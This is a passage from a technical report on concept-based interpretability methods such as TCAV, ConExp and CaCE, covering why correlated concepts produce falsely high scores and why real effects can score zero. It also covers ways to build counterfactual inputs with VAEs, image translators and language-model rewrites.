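With a yes-or-no concept, the pattern points in the same direction as the difference of means. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) recommends patterns as concept vectors for this reason. In one toy example, the concept cannot affect the model's score because its direction is at right angles to the model's weights. The pattern correctly gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle of the noise, whereas the filter's sensitivity changed with the angle. When a concept was added to or removed from an image, patterns were also closer than filters to the real change in activations, at every convolutional layer of an image network and on all three datasets.

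In the bicycle example, however, the filter is the better of the two. The covariance matrix has 0.26 on its diagonal and 0.20 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the filter (100, 8) gives (27.6, 22.1), which is the direction (1, 0.8) again, so the conversion brings back all the error the probe had removed.

The noise in the toy example cancels out in the averages because it is independent of the concept, but bicycles don't cancel out because they are correlated with cars. A pattern accurately describes which activations go together with cars, but this is again a correlation. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

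Their main test of TCAV could not have revealed the problem either. They used computer-generated birds whose class depended on a single body part, and scored only the part that defined each class. The network had to use all of these parts, so a method that gave high scores to everything would have passed.

### Correlated concepts in trained networks

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this kind of overlap in networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Attributes that often occur together, such as beards and moustaches, had vectors that pointed in similar directions. To show what such a vector contains, the team moved an image generator's internal code along the "necktie" vector. The faces gained neckties, but some also gained moustaches and glasses.

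One remedy is to train all the concept vectors together and penalize any pair that is not at right angles. The "necktie" vector then added neckties while changing the rest of the face much less. The penalty needs careful tuning, because a very heavy one produced vectors that were at right angles but no longer detected their concepts well.

Concept vectors at right angles can still point in the wrong directions. In the bicycle example, the vectors (1, 0.8) for "car" and (0.8, 1) for "bicycle" are mirror images, so rotating them apart by equal amounts puts both exactly on the true axes. If cars instead appear in 99% of the bicycle photographs and half of the others, the same procedure leaves the car vector tilted about 3 degrees towards the bicycle axis, and the TCAV score is still 1. The penalty could also remove a real effect if the network uses cars and represents them partly along the bicycle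 axis.

The most direct evidence of false high scores in a realistic network comes from Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that never contained a microscope-lens artefact. They then inserted the lens into new sets of images, mostly alongside melanoma, and scored the concept "microscope lens" on these sets. The correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94 across the sets.

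The classifier was the same each time, so its reliance on the lens could not have changed. Yet a linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. Scores from two kinds of concept vector stayed high throughout. A correlation in the images used for scoring is therefore enough to produce a false high score, even if the model's training data did not contain it. (A network that has never seen a lens could still react to one, for instance because the lens hides part of the skin. The experiment shows that the network had not learned to use the lens as a sign of melanoma, not that the lens had no effect at all.)

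In simulations where the concepts affecting the network were known, the probe's score for irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold as their correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6. The same study also examined a network that estimates people's ages from brain scans. Apart from age, the probe ranked employment status and sex highest. After accounting for age and the other concepts, a statistical test found no sign that the network's estimate depended on either. Employment status is correlated with age, so one can partly guess it from an estimate of age.

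The paper's method, ICON, uses all the labelled concepts and the true label together to explain the variation in a layer. When two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one. The microscope lens scored less than 1% in the network's last two layers, and scores for irrelevant concepts barely grew as the correlation increased.

This rule for sharing credit is a convention chosen to avoid false high scores, so it can give too little credit to a weaker concept that the model uses. ICON also can't correct for an unlabelled concept, although including the true label helps if the missing concept is closely tied to that label. For the network's final output, as opposed to its inner layers, an ordinary regression on all the concepts at once did about as well as ICON, so most of the improvement there seems to come from considering the concepts together.

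### How large the false scores are

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues had already compared ConExp and TCAV with true effects on images that they could alter. They used four kinds of image:

- **Bars.** Each image shows one bar. The class is its orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. To get the true effect, they recoloured each bar and ran the classifier again.
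- **Scenes.** The classes are bathrooms and showers, and the concept is an object pasted at a fixed place in the picture. They chose these classes because they are easy to confuse. With more distinct classes, the classifiers tended to ignore the object.
- **Faces.** The classes are women and men in CelebA, and the concept is blonde hair. Here the "true" effect is itself an estimate, from an image generator that changed the hair colour.
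- **Digits.** The classes are the ten handwritten digits, each with its own typical colour, and the concept is the colour.

The experiments with two-class images varied how often the concept appeared in each class. This report adds the column "Correlation alone", which shows the ConExp of a perfect classifier that ignores the concept, assuming the classes are equally large.

| Images | Concept's share in each class | True effect | Correlation alone | ConExp | TCAV |
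|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Scenes | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
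| Faces | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces | 99% / 50% | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Faces | 98% / 2% | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Faces | 95% / 5% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Faces | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

ConExp was higher than the true effect in every row. For the bars, it was within 0.05 of what the correlation alone would produce, so it gave almost no information about whether the classifier used colour. In the 60/40 rows, ConExp was similar for the bars (0.21) and the scenes (0.23), even though the bar classifier ignored the colour completely and the scene classifier made some use of the object.

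For the digits, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058 as the colours became less typical of each digit, while ConExp fell from 0.154 to 0.118. These numbers are smaller because each is the average change in probability over ten classes.

TCAV is the share of signs that are positive, and its neutral value is 0.5. In the TCAV column, the 0.76 for the first set of bars is a false positive because it is well above 0.5, but its difference from the true effect of 0.00 has no meaning. TCAV also has little room to show how strong an effect is. Between two of the scene classifiers, the true effect more than doubled, from 0.33 to 0.69, while TCAV rose only from 0.94 to 1.00. In a separate run with a 90/10 colour split, the bar classifier learned to ignore colour when it had enough training data, but TCAV was still 1.

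(The TCAV values reported for the digits, from 0.12 to 0.16, can't be ordinary shares if a high value is supposed to mean an important concept. They are presumably some kind of average over the classes and colours.)

### Whether the ranking can be trusted

The 2019 results are weak evidence that scores that are too high can still rank concepts correctly. ConExp put the bar, scene and digit classifiers in the right order by true effect and swapped only one pair of face classifiers, but each of these rankings compares several classifiers on the same concept. A stronger correlation in the training data raises both ConExp and the classifier's real reliance on that concept.

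An auditor usually wants to rank different concepts for one classifier, which is harder. Suppose the bicycle classifier also adds 0.05 to its output when the sky is bright, and bright skies are unrelated to cars and bicycles. The ConExp and CaCE of "bright sky" are then both 0.05. The ConExp of "car" is 0.64, so ConExp ranks "car" far above "bright sky" even though the classifier ignores cars.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, call a method order-faithful if it avoids such mistakes on average. For a method $S$ and any two concept changes $C_1$ and $C_2$, this means

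$$\mathbb{E}[S(f, C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(f, C_2)] \iff \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_1) > \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_2)$$

The scores don't have to match the effects in size, but the comparison does account for sign, so a concept that strongly lowers the output ranks below one with no effect.

They prove that no method can guarantee the right order if it uses only three facts about each input: the input itself, the model's output and the value of the concept being scored. ConExp is such a method. The proof builds two situations that look identical in the data but have different effects. Here is a version with cars:

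1. Start with a model $f$ for which adding a car has an effect of 0.3 and a bright sky has an effect of 0.1. The gap is $d = 0.2$. Suppose the method ranks them correctly.
2. Add a hidden variable $H$ that causes the presence or absence of cars. It is 1 in every scene with a car and 0 in every scene without one.
3. Define a new model that also responds to $H$:

$$f' = f + 2d \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{no car}] - 2d \cdot \mathbf{1}[H = 0]$$

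4. In the data, a scene has no car exactly when $H = 0$, so the two added terms always cancel. The new model gives the same outputs as the old one, and the method gives the same scores.
5. Now intervene on cars. This leaves $H$ as it was, so the terms no longer cancel. Removing the car adds $2d = 0.4$ to the output compared with including it. The effect of adding a car is therefore 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

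A bright sky still has an effect of 0.1, so the true order has reversed. The method still ranks cars first, and this time it is wrong. (In the published proof, the two added terms have the opposite signs. That would raise the effect of cars to 0.7 and leave the order unchanged, but exchanging the signs repairs the argument.)

The construction is somewhat artificial because the new model responds directly to $H$, whereas a real classifier receives only the photograph. Gat and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that $H$could instead alter the input before it reaches the model, for example by adding exhaust haze to every scene with a car. A classifier could respond to the haze and the car in opposite ways, and photographs in which the two always appear together would not show this.

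The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to TCAV, which uses the network's gradients as well as its outputs. But TCAV can rank concepts in the wrong order even without a hidden variable. In the bright-sky example, it can't rank "car" below "bright sky" because "car" has the maximum score of 1.

The second part of the theorem is that methods based on approximate counterfactual inputs are always order-faithful. This follows almost directly from how Gat and colleagues define such an input. The model's output on it may differ from the output on the true counterfactual, but the errors must average to zero. Averaging over many inputs therefore gives CaCE itself, and so the right order. A particular way of editing photographs or text may not meet this condition. If an image generator tends to add a bicycle when asked for a car, its errors will not average to zero, and "car" can again get a high score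 because of the bicycles.

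## Why a concept present in the data can get a zero

A bicycle classifier can process thousands of photographs with cars, and the concept "car" can still get a score of zero. The zero is correct if the classifier ignores cars, but misleading if it uses them and the measurement fails to detect this. Telling these cases apart takes further measurements.

### Concepts that a model encodes but does not use

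Networks often encode properties that their task does not require, so a zero can be correct even when a probe can easily read the concept from the network's activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of mixed-tense sentences. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing.

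Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which came from earlier training. With random initial vectors, the figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In another test, the team inserted the letter "c" at random into half of a set of artificial strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe still detected it well above chance.

These experiments show that a readable concept need not be useful, but they did not measure how tense affects the output, so they don't show that it has no effect.

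Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, went further and altered the activations. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to continue strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the last one still open. A probe could read the number of open brackets at each point (the depth) with a correlation of 0.67. Removing the depth directions from the activations did not reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task, but accuracy fell by 97 percentage points when the team blocked the network's attention from each closing bracket to its partner.

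An appendix gives reason to doubt that this is a true zero. The team also removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors a transformer compares to decide where to attend. Attention to the correct bracket then fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from a starting value close to 1. Removing the directions from the last block, where the probe had found them, probably did so little because the attention step was already over. A zero effect at one place in a network therefore doesn't rule out that the network uses the concept at another.

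Larger language models have many internal features that are active without much affecting the output. Researchers find these features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first by statistical association barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. They picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, but across four models the typical effect of a feature, estimated from gradients, was only 3% to 5% of what its association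 with the output implied.

Whether a model uses a concept is often a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to give false answers to true-or-false questions and examined a probe for truth. Removing 16 features that the probe relied on, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped 6% of the answers. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped 13%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

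A score can also be near zero because someone measured the wrong output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores a feature by whether amplifying it makes its own associated words more likely. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary" but had an output score of only 0.000005. When the team amplified it heavily, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature did affect the output, but the score measured only its effect on words like "primary".

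A network can use a concept in its computation without its output depending on that concept. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one part of a network might respond to cars while another part always cancels out that response's effect on the output. A zero for the effect of cars on the output would then be correct, even though cars change the activations.

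### The "weather" example

Concepts that an algorithm discovers by itself are especially likely to have no effect. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a review that calls a film "a hot mess" and complains about the acting and directing. A model rates the review 90% likely to be negative. Because "hot" often appears next to "mess", an explanation method might list "weather" as a reason for the rating. Removing "weather" leaves the prediction at 90%, so its impact is zero, while removing "directing" lowers the prediction to 60%.

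Their method, HI-Concept, is designed to avoid concepts like "weather". It trains a small network to compress a layer's activations into a few concept values and then reconstruct the activations from them. The training rewards both accurate reconstruction and concepts whose removal changes the model's prediction. One test used news articles classified by the language model Llama-7B and measured the share of predictions that the reconstruction could reproduce. Removing one HI-Concept concept changed this share by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 3 points for an earlier method without this reward. Some of this advantage is built in, because the training rewards nearly the same thing that the evaluation measures.

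The same experiments also show why one should not dismiss every concept with zero impact. Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data with a few directions, produced ten concepts for a smaller news classifier. Together they reproduced 99.99% of its predictions, but removing one changed this figure by only 0.03 points on average. Since 0.03 is an average over ten concepts, no single removal can have changed the figure by more than 0.3 points.

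These ten zeros cannot all be true, because removing all ten concepts would make the reconstruction identical for every article. It could then match the classifier on only about a quarter of the articles if the four news topics were equally common. The concepts therefore have an effect together, even though none of them matters much alone.

### Redundancy

Suppose a model flags a restaurant review as negative if it complains about the food or the service. Let $A$ and $B$ be 1 when the review contains each complaint, so that the output is $\max(A, B)$. For a review with both complaints:

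| What we remove | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | |
| The food complaint | 1 | 0 |
| The service complaint | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | −1 |

Both individual effects are zero, even though the output depends only on these two concepts. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller warns that methods that remove one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

When either of two complaints is enough to change the output by 1, removing just one from a review that contains both has no effect, so each gets a zero. Removing both together shows their effect, as does removing the complaint from reviews that contain only one, where the output changes by 1. Shapley values also detect the effect. Each complaint adds 1 when revealed first and 0 when revealed second, so each scores the average, 0.5.

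Trained networks contain a lot of redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, parts that move information between words, help the model write "Mary". The model's raw score for the right name is normally 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. Removing all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

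A backup of this kind can be harder to find than the second complaint in a review, because it may do nothing until the main heads fail. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed as an irrelevant component, in which case no score based only on these three measurements in the intact model can tell the two apart.

Their solution is to remove the main heads first, measure the effect of removing each remaining head, and rank the heads by how much this effect has grown compared with the intact model. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When the team instead started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the backups ranked no better than chance. Although the experiment tested heads, the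 same procedure would work for concepts, by removing the ones known to matter and then scoring the rest again.

Redundancy also depends on how one divides up the network. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words changed the model's predictions by a negligible amount. Other units carried the same information. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. (This ratio does not tell us how large the damage was in absolute terms.)

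The choice of sparse autoencoder can also affect the result. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed features that each respond to a single word and checked whether the word kept roughly the same rank among the model's predictions at that layer. In Gemma-3-1B, the word kept roughly the same rank for 91% of the features from one autoencoder family and 68% of those from another. Someone using the first family would conclude that more features are dispensable, even though the model is the same.

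Removing concepts jointly can also miss concepts that affect the output. If the output is $A - B$ and both concepts are present, removing either one changes the output by 1, but removing both leaves it at 0. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore calls components unimportant only if the output stays the same for every combination of removals. Ten concepts already give 1,024 combinations, so in practice one can only test a sample.

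### Cancellation

Effects of opposite sign can cancel out in the average. An extreme case is the earlier example of two fair coins, here $A$ and $B$, where the output is 1 if exactly one of them lands heads (written as 1 below):

| $B$ | Output if $A = 0$ | Output if $A = 1$ | Effect of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The CaCE of $A$ is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and its observational difference is also zero, even though every individual effect is +1 or −1.

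Language has many milder examples. "Unpredictable" is usually praise for a film's plot but criticism of a car's steering. If a sentiment model handles both correctly, the concept's average effect could be close to zero on a mixed set of reviews. The positive and negative effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, but partial cancellation can make a strong effect look weak. For example, if $B$ were 1 for 60% of inputs, the average effect of $A$ would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

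*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes a similar pattern when researchers steer language models by amplifying a feature. The effect varies between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what they intended.

To avoid this problem, one can look at the individual effects before averaging them. A histogram would show two groups, at +1 and −1. One can also average the absolute values, as Zhao and colleagues do in their version of CaCE, which gives 1 for the coins. But if imperfect edits randomly shift the output up or down by 0.05, an unused concept will score 0.05 instead of zero, so one needs to compare the result with the score of a concept known to have no effect. If the effects differ, splitting the inputs by other concepts may explain why, and in this example splitting by $B$ explains the difference completely.

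### Saturation

Suppose a classifier adds up its evidence for "bicycle" into a number $s$ and outputs $\min(1, s)$. In a clear photograph, the wheels contribute 2 and nothing else contributes, so $s = 2$ and the output is 1. Slightly more or less evidence would still give 1, so the gradient is 0. But removing the wheels reduces both $s$ and the output to 0.

TCAV counts only positive responses, so it could make this zero effect look negative. If every photograph were saturated, "wheels" would score 0 instead of the neutral 0.5, as though wheels made the classifier less likely to predict "bicycle". TCAV normally uses the raw class score, which avoids saturation in the final step from scores to probabilities but not earlier in the network.

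Integrated gradients handles this example correctly. The gradient is 1 from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$ and 0 from $s = 1$ to $s = 2$, so the total attribution is 1.

Removing a concept can also fail to reveal saturation. If the wheels contributed only 0.8 of the 2, removing them would leave $s = 1.2$, and the output would still be 1. This is another case of redundancy, since the remaining evidence is enough to produce the same output. Photographs in which the bicycle is partly hidden would be more informative, because the wheels might affect the output in those cases.

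Varying the size of the change also helps. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a removal tests only one point on a scale, so it cannot distinguish a gradual response from a sudden one. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the effects of small changes to a feature very accurately. But when they changed features by five times their highest observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half its size in most cases.

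A coarse measure of the output can also hide an effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features of GPT-2 that respond to particular names, in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing fifteen of them together left 98% of the answers correct, so they had little effect on accuracy. But removing one feature reduced the margin between the right and wrong names by 0.67 on average when the name it responds to was the right answer, and had almost no effect on other sentences. Finding this effect requires measuring the margin instead of the final answer, in sentences where the name is relevant.

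### A concept without a single direction

TCAV and linear probes assume a concept corresponds to one direction in the layer's activations. Suppose instead a layer has a unit whose activation is +1 for a car facing left, −1 for a car facing right and 0 when there is no car. The rest of the network squares this number, so its output is 1 for any car and 0 otherwise, which makes the effect of "car" 1.

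If cars face each way equally often, the average activation is 0 both with and without cars. The difference of means is therefore zero, and in a finite sample its direction is random. A step in either direction raises the output for half of the cars and lowers it for the other half, so TCAV is 0.5, its neutral value, even though the network detects every car. A probe that can learn curved boundaries would solve this, since squaring the activation makes the cars easy to separate from everything else.

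Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, argue that such failures are likely in early layers, where the network has not yet formed the concept, and in late layers, where it has merged the concept into others. They suggest replacing the linear probe with a copy of the network from the chosen layer onwards, retrained to detect the concept. If the copy also fails, they conclude that the concept can't influence the output through that layer, because the original layers have no more capacity than the copy.

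This is a better test than a linear probe, but a failure doesn't quite prove that the layer doesn't encode the concept. The retraining may go wrong, or there may be too few examples. The layer might also encode the concept in only a few kinds of input, possibly the ones where the concept affects the output, so that the copy performs little better than chance overall.

In text, a concept can also get a zero because the analysis looks at the wrong word. Guo and colleagues examined probes that read only the activations at the last word of a prompt. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, these probes implied no effect for about a third of the features tested, although gradients taken over every position in the prompt indicated one. Almost none of these features were ever active at the last word. The threshold for an effect was only a thousandth of a standard deviation of the output, so some of the missed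 effects may be tiny.

### An edit that leaves the concept in place

Finally, a concept can get a zero because the edit didn't fully remove it. An edit meant to remove a complaint about service might delete "the waiter was rude" but leave "we didn't tip him". An edit to a photograph might remove a car but leave its shadow and reflection. If the model responds to what remains, its output may not change.

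Failed edits reduce the estimated effect in proportion to the share that fail. Suppose removing a concept properly would lower the output by 0.5, but only 10% of the edits succeed and the rest change nothing. The average drop is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is easy to mistake for no effect. People or a separate classifier can check whether the concept is still present in the edited inputs.

The same problem arises when researchers remove a concept from the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an attempt to remove a yes-or-no property from two layers of a language model. In layer 24, a probe could still detect the property afterwards with a score between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. In layer 32, the score fell to about 0.6 in some settings. The model's behaviour did not change, but the paper draws no conclusion from this because unchanged behaviour is evidence only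 if the removal worked.

This check requires a new probe trained on the altered activations. An old probe may fail simply because the alteration disturbed the direction it relied on. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tried to remove information about which language a text was in, but a probe retrained on the altered activations could still identify the language. If the new probe succeeds, the zero is not yet evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, though the probe's success doesn't show that the model does use it.

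### What to measure after a zero

A true zero looks the same as a zero with another cause, so arguing that a concept has no effect requires ruling out the other explanations. Besides the cases above, a zero can result from holding mediators fixed or from having too little data.

| Kind of zero | What the model does | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|
| True zero | Encodes the concept, but its output does not depend on it | Individual effects on varied inputs, after checking that the edits worked |
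| Redundancy | Uses the concept, but another concept or a backup is enough by itself | The effect of removing both, and the effect on inputs where only one is present |
| Joint removal that balances out | Uses two concepts with opposite effects | The effect of removing each one separately |
| Cancellation | Raises its output for some inputs and lowers it for others | The spread of individual effects, and the average effect within groups of inputs |
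| Saturation | Uses the concept, but already has more evidence than it needs | The effect of complete removal, of changes of several sizes, and of removal on less clear-cut inputs |
| Wrong or coarse output | Changes something that the score does not count | Raw scores or margins, and other outputs that the concept might affect |
| No single direction | Encodes the concept in a curved or scattered way, or at another layer or word | A non-linear probe, other layers and positions, and the effect of changing the input itself |
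| Failed edit | Responds to traces of the concept that the edit left behind | Whether people, a separate classifier or a retrained probe can still detect the concept |

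## Measuring the effect by changing the concept in the input

Many of the measurements that can explain a zero, or expose a false high score, need pairs of inputs that differ in one concept. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the two values to compare. "Car" against "no car" is still vague, because removing a car could leave an empty road or a parked van in its place.
2. Decide what may change along with the concept. A car's shadow should go with the car, but it is less obvious whether an applicant's education should change with their gender.
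3. Take a sample of real inputs and make a counterfactual version of each.
4. Run the model on both versions and subtract. The order must stay the same (say, output with a car minus output without), whichever version is the original.
5. Average the differences.
6. Inspect the edited inputs to check that the concept changed and that nothing else did, apart from what step 2 allows.

The average in step 5 depends on which inputs are included. Suppose cars raise a classifier's output by 0.4 in dim scenes and have no effect in bright ones. Half of all the photographs are dim, but 80% of those with cars are dim. Removing the cars from the photographs that have them gives an average effect of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The causal concept effect (CaCE) for the whole collection is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and estimating it also requires adding cars to the photographs without them. The estimator that Gat and colleagues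 use for text includes changes in both directions between two values of a concept. If a text has neither value, they compare two rewritten versions of it, one with each value.

### Total or direct effect

Step 2 can decide whether the answer is zero. Suppose a hiring model looks only at education, which is 1 for applicants with a degree and 0 for the rest:

$$\text{score} = 0.2 + 0.5 \times \text{education}$$

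Suppose also that 70% of men and 50% of women have a degree, and that gender causes this gap. If we change gender and let education change with it, the average score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 for men and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 for women. The total effect of gender is therefore 0.10. If we change the gender on each CV but keep the degree the same, no score changes, so the direct effect is 0.

An auditor can use the direct effect to check whether the model responds to gender itself. The total effect measures how much the scores would differ if everyone were a man rather than a woman, including any difference that arises because gender affects education. Someone who worries that the model passes on the effects of unequal access to education needs the total effect.

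The 0.10 is a causal effect only because of the assumption about the gap. If the gap instead arose because the company advertised to men at universities and to women at job centres, changing an applicant's gender would not change their education. Both effects would then be 0, and the 0.10 would be only an observational difference.

Researchers disagree about which effect makes the better explanation. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure direct effects because they want to check the reasons that language models give for their answers. They expect these reasons to name the concepts that influenced the answer directly, rather than those that influenced it only through other concepts.

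Bjøru and colleagues prefer total effects because a direct effect depends on which concepts the analyst lists, while a total effect does not. Suppose a classifier guesses whether the person in a photograph is young. If "young" is the only concept on the list, its direct effect equals its total effect. If the list also includes grey hair and glasses, the part of the effect that passes through them no longer counts as direct. If the list included every visible sign of age, the direct effect would be zero, because age can affect the photograph only through what is visible.

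This is a good reason to name the concepts held fixed when reporting a direct effect, but it doesn't make the total effect the right answer to the auditor's question.

### Controlling the generator directly

The most reliable counterfactual inputs come from the program that generated the originals. When Goyal and colleagues recoloured their bars, they knew that each bar's position and width stayed the same. Toker and colleagues had less control over the texts they generated, because a language model produced the wording.

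The drawback is that the result applies to the artificial process. In the bathroom and shower scenes, Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of pasting in one cut-out. A real object would vary in size, cast a shadow and perhaps hide something important.

Pasting is also riskier with a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs. It might react to the hard edges around the pasted object, and the measured effect of the object would then include the effect of the edges. The study's scene classifiers were trained on images with pasted objects, so this risk was smaller for them.

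### Conditional VAEs

Ordinary photographs don't come from a known program, so the process that generates them has to be approximated. Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image, with some randomness, into a short list of numbers called the code. The decoder turns a code back into an image. "Conditional" means that both networks also receive the class label and the value of the concept. If the concept is a bar's color, the decoder receives the color separately, so the code should ideally contain only the image's other properties, such as the bar's position and width.

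They estimated CaCE with this VAE in two ways. Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder:

1. Draw a random code and choose a class label.
2. Decode the code twice with the same label, once for each value of the concept.
3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract.
4. Repeat with many codes and average.

EncDec-CaCE starts from real images:

1. Encode a real image together with its class label and concept value, and draw a code from the resulting distribution.
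2. Decode this code with the other value of the concept.
3. Run the classifier on the real image and the generated one, and subtract in the order that the concept values require.
4. Average over the images.

EncDec-CaCE can also estimate the effect for an individual image, because it starts from a particular one. Goyal and colleagues trained one classifier on faces where 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one woman in glasses, its predicted probability of "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the VAE removed the glasses, an effect of 0.48. For a classifier trained with a 60/40 split, removing the glasses from another face lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

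The two estimates can differ a lot. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the true effect of colour was 0.58. Dec-CaCE gave 0.59, but EncDec-CaCE gave 0.30.

Goyal and colleagues don't explain this gap. A likely reason is that the code still contained the colour. The encoder takes the original image as input, so the code for a red bar may include some of its redness, and the decoder may then produce a reddish bar even when the colour is set to green. Dec-CaCE samples its codes at random, so they don't come from a bar that already had a colour. If the recolouring worked for half the bars and did nothing for the rest, the estimate would be 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29, close to the reported value. EncDec-CaCE was accurate on the coloured digits, so the problem doesn't arise with every dataset.

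Another weakness of EncDec-CaCE is that it compares a real image with a generated one. If the decoder blurs everything slightly, the blur's effect on the classifier becomes part of the estimate. One could avoid this by also encoding and decoding the original without changing the concept, then comparing the two generated images.

A more basic problem with both methods is that the VAE learns from the same correlated data as the classifier, so it might generate cars when it is supposed to generate bicycles, as Goyal and colleagues warn. Giving the VAE the class label helps to separate the concept from the class, but not from unlabelled things, such as street lamps that usually appear with cars.

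*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to time series by changing a concept inside a sparse autoencoder and decoding the result into a new series.

### Image translation

An image translator edits an existing picture instead of rebuilding it from a short code. StarGAN, which Bjøru and colleagues used for their grey-hair result, takes a photograph and a list of the concepts the new version should have. It is trained so that separate classifiers detect those concepts in the new picture, and so that translating the new picture back to its old concepts recovers the original photograph.

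The edits usually keep the person recognisable, but Bjøru and colleagues describe several ways in which they can mislead:

- The translator learns from correlated photographs. If "young" is the only concept it knows, it may give people grey hair whenever it makes them old. Training it on both concepts encourages it to keep them apart.
- CelebA labels everyone as either young or not. The translator therefore moves faces towards a typical young or old face even when the request leaves age unchanged. Someone who is nearly old may come out looking younger. If the request was to add glasses, the glasses will get the credit for a change caused by the younger face.
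- Rare concepts produce worse pictures, which is probably why the grey-haired ones looked poorer than the rest.

As a control, each photograph can be translated without changing any concept. If the classifier's output still changes, part of the measured effect comes from the translator.

### Rewriting by a language model

For text, Gat and colleagues ask a large language model to change one concept and keep certain others the same. For the earlier review with the rude waiter, a good rewrite makes the waiter friendly and keeps the praise for the lobster and the decor. If the rewrite also dropped the praise for the decor, the difference in the explained model's output would partly reflect that omission.

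The causal graph determines which concepts the prompt should mention. The language model should keep confounders fixed. It should also keep mediators fixed for a direct effect, but let them change for a total effect.

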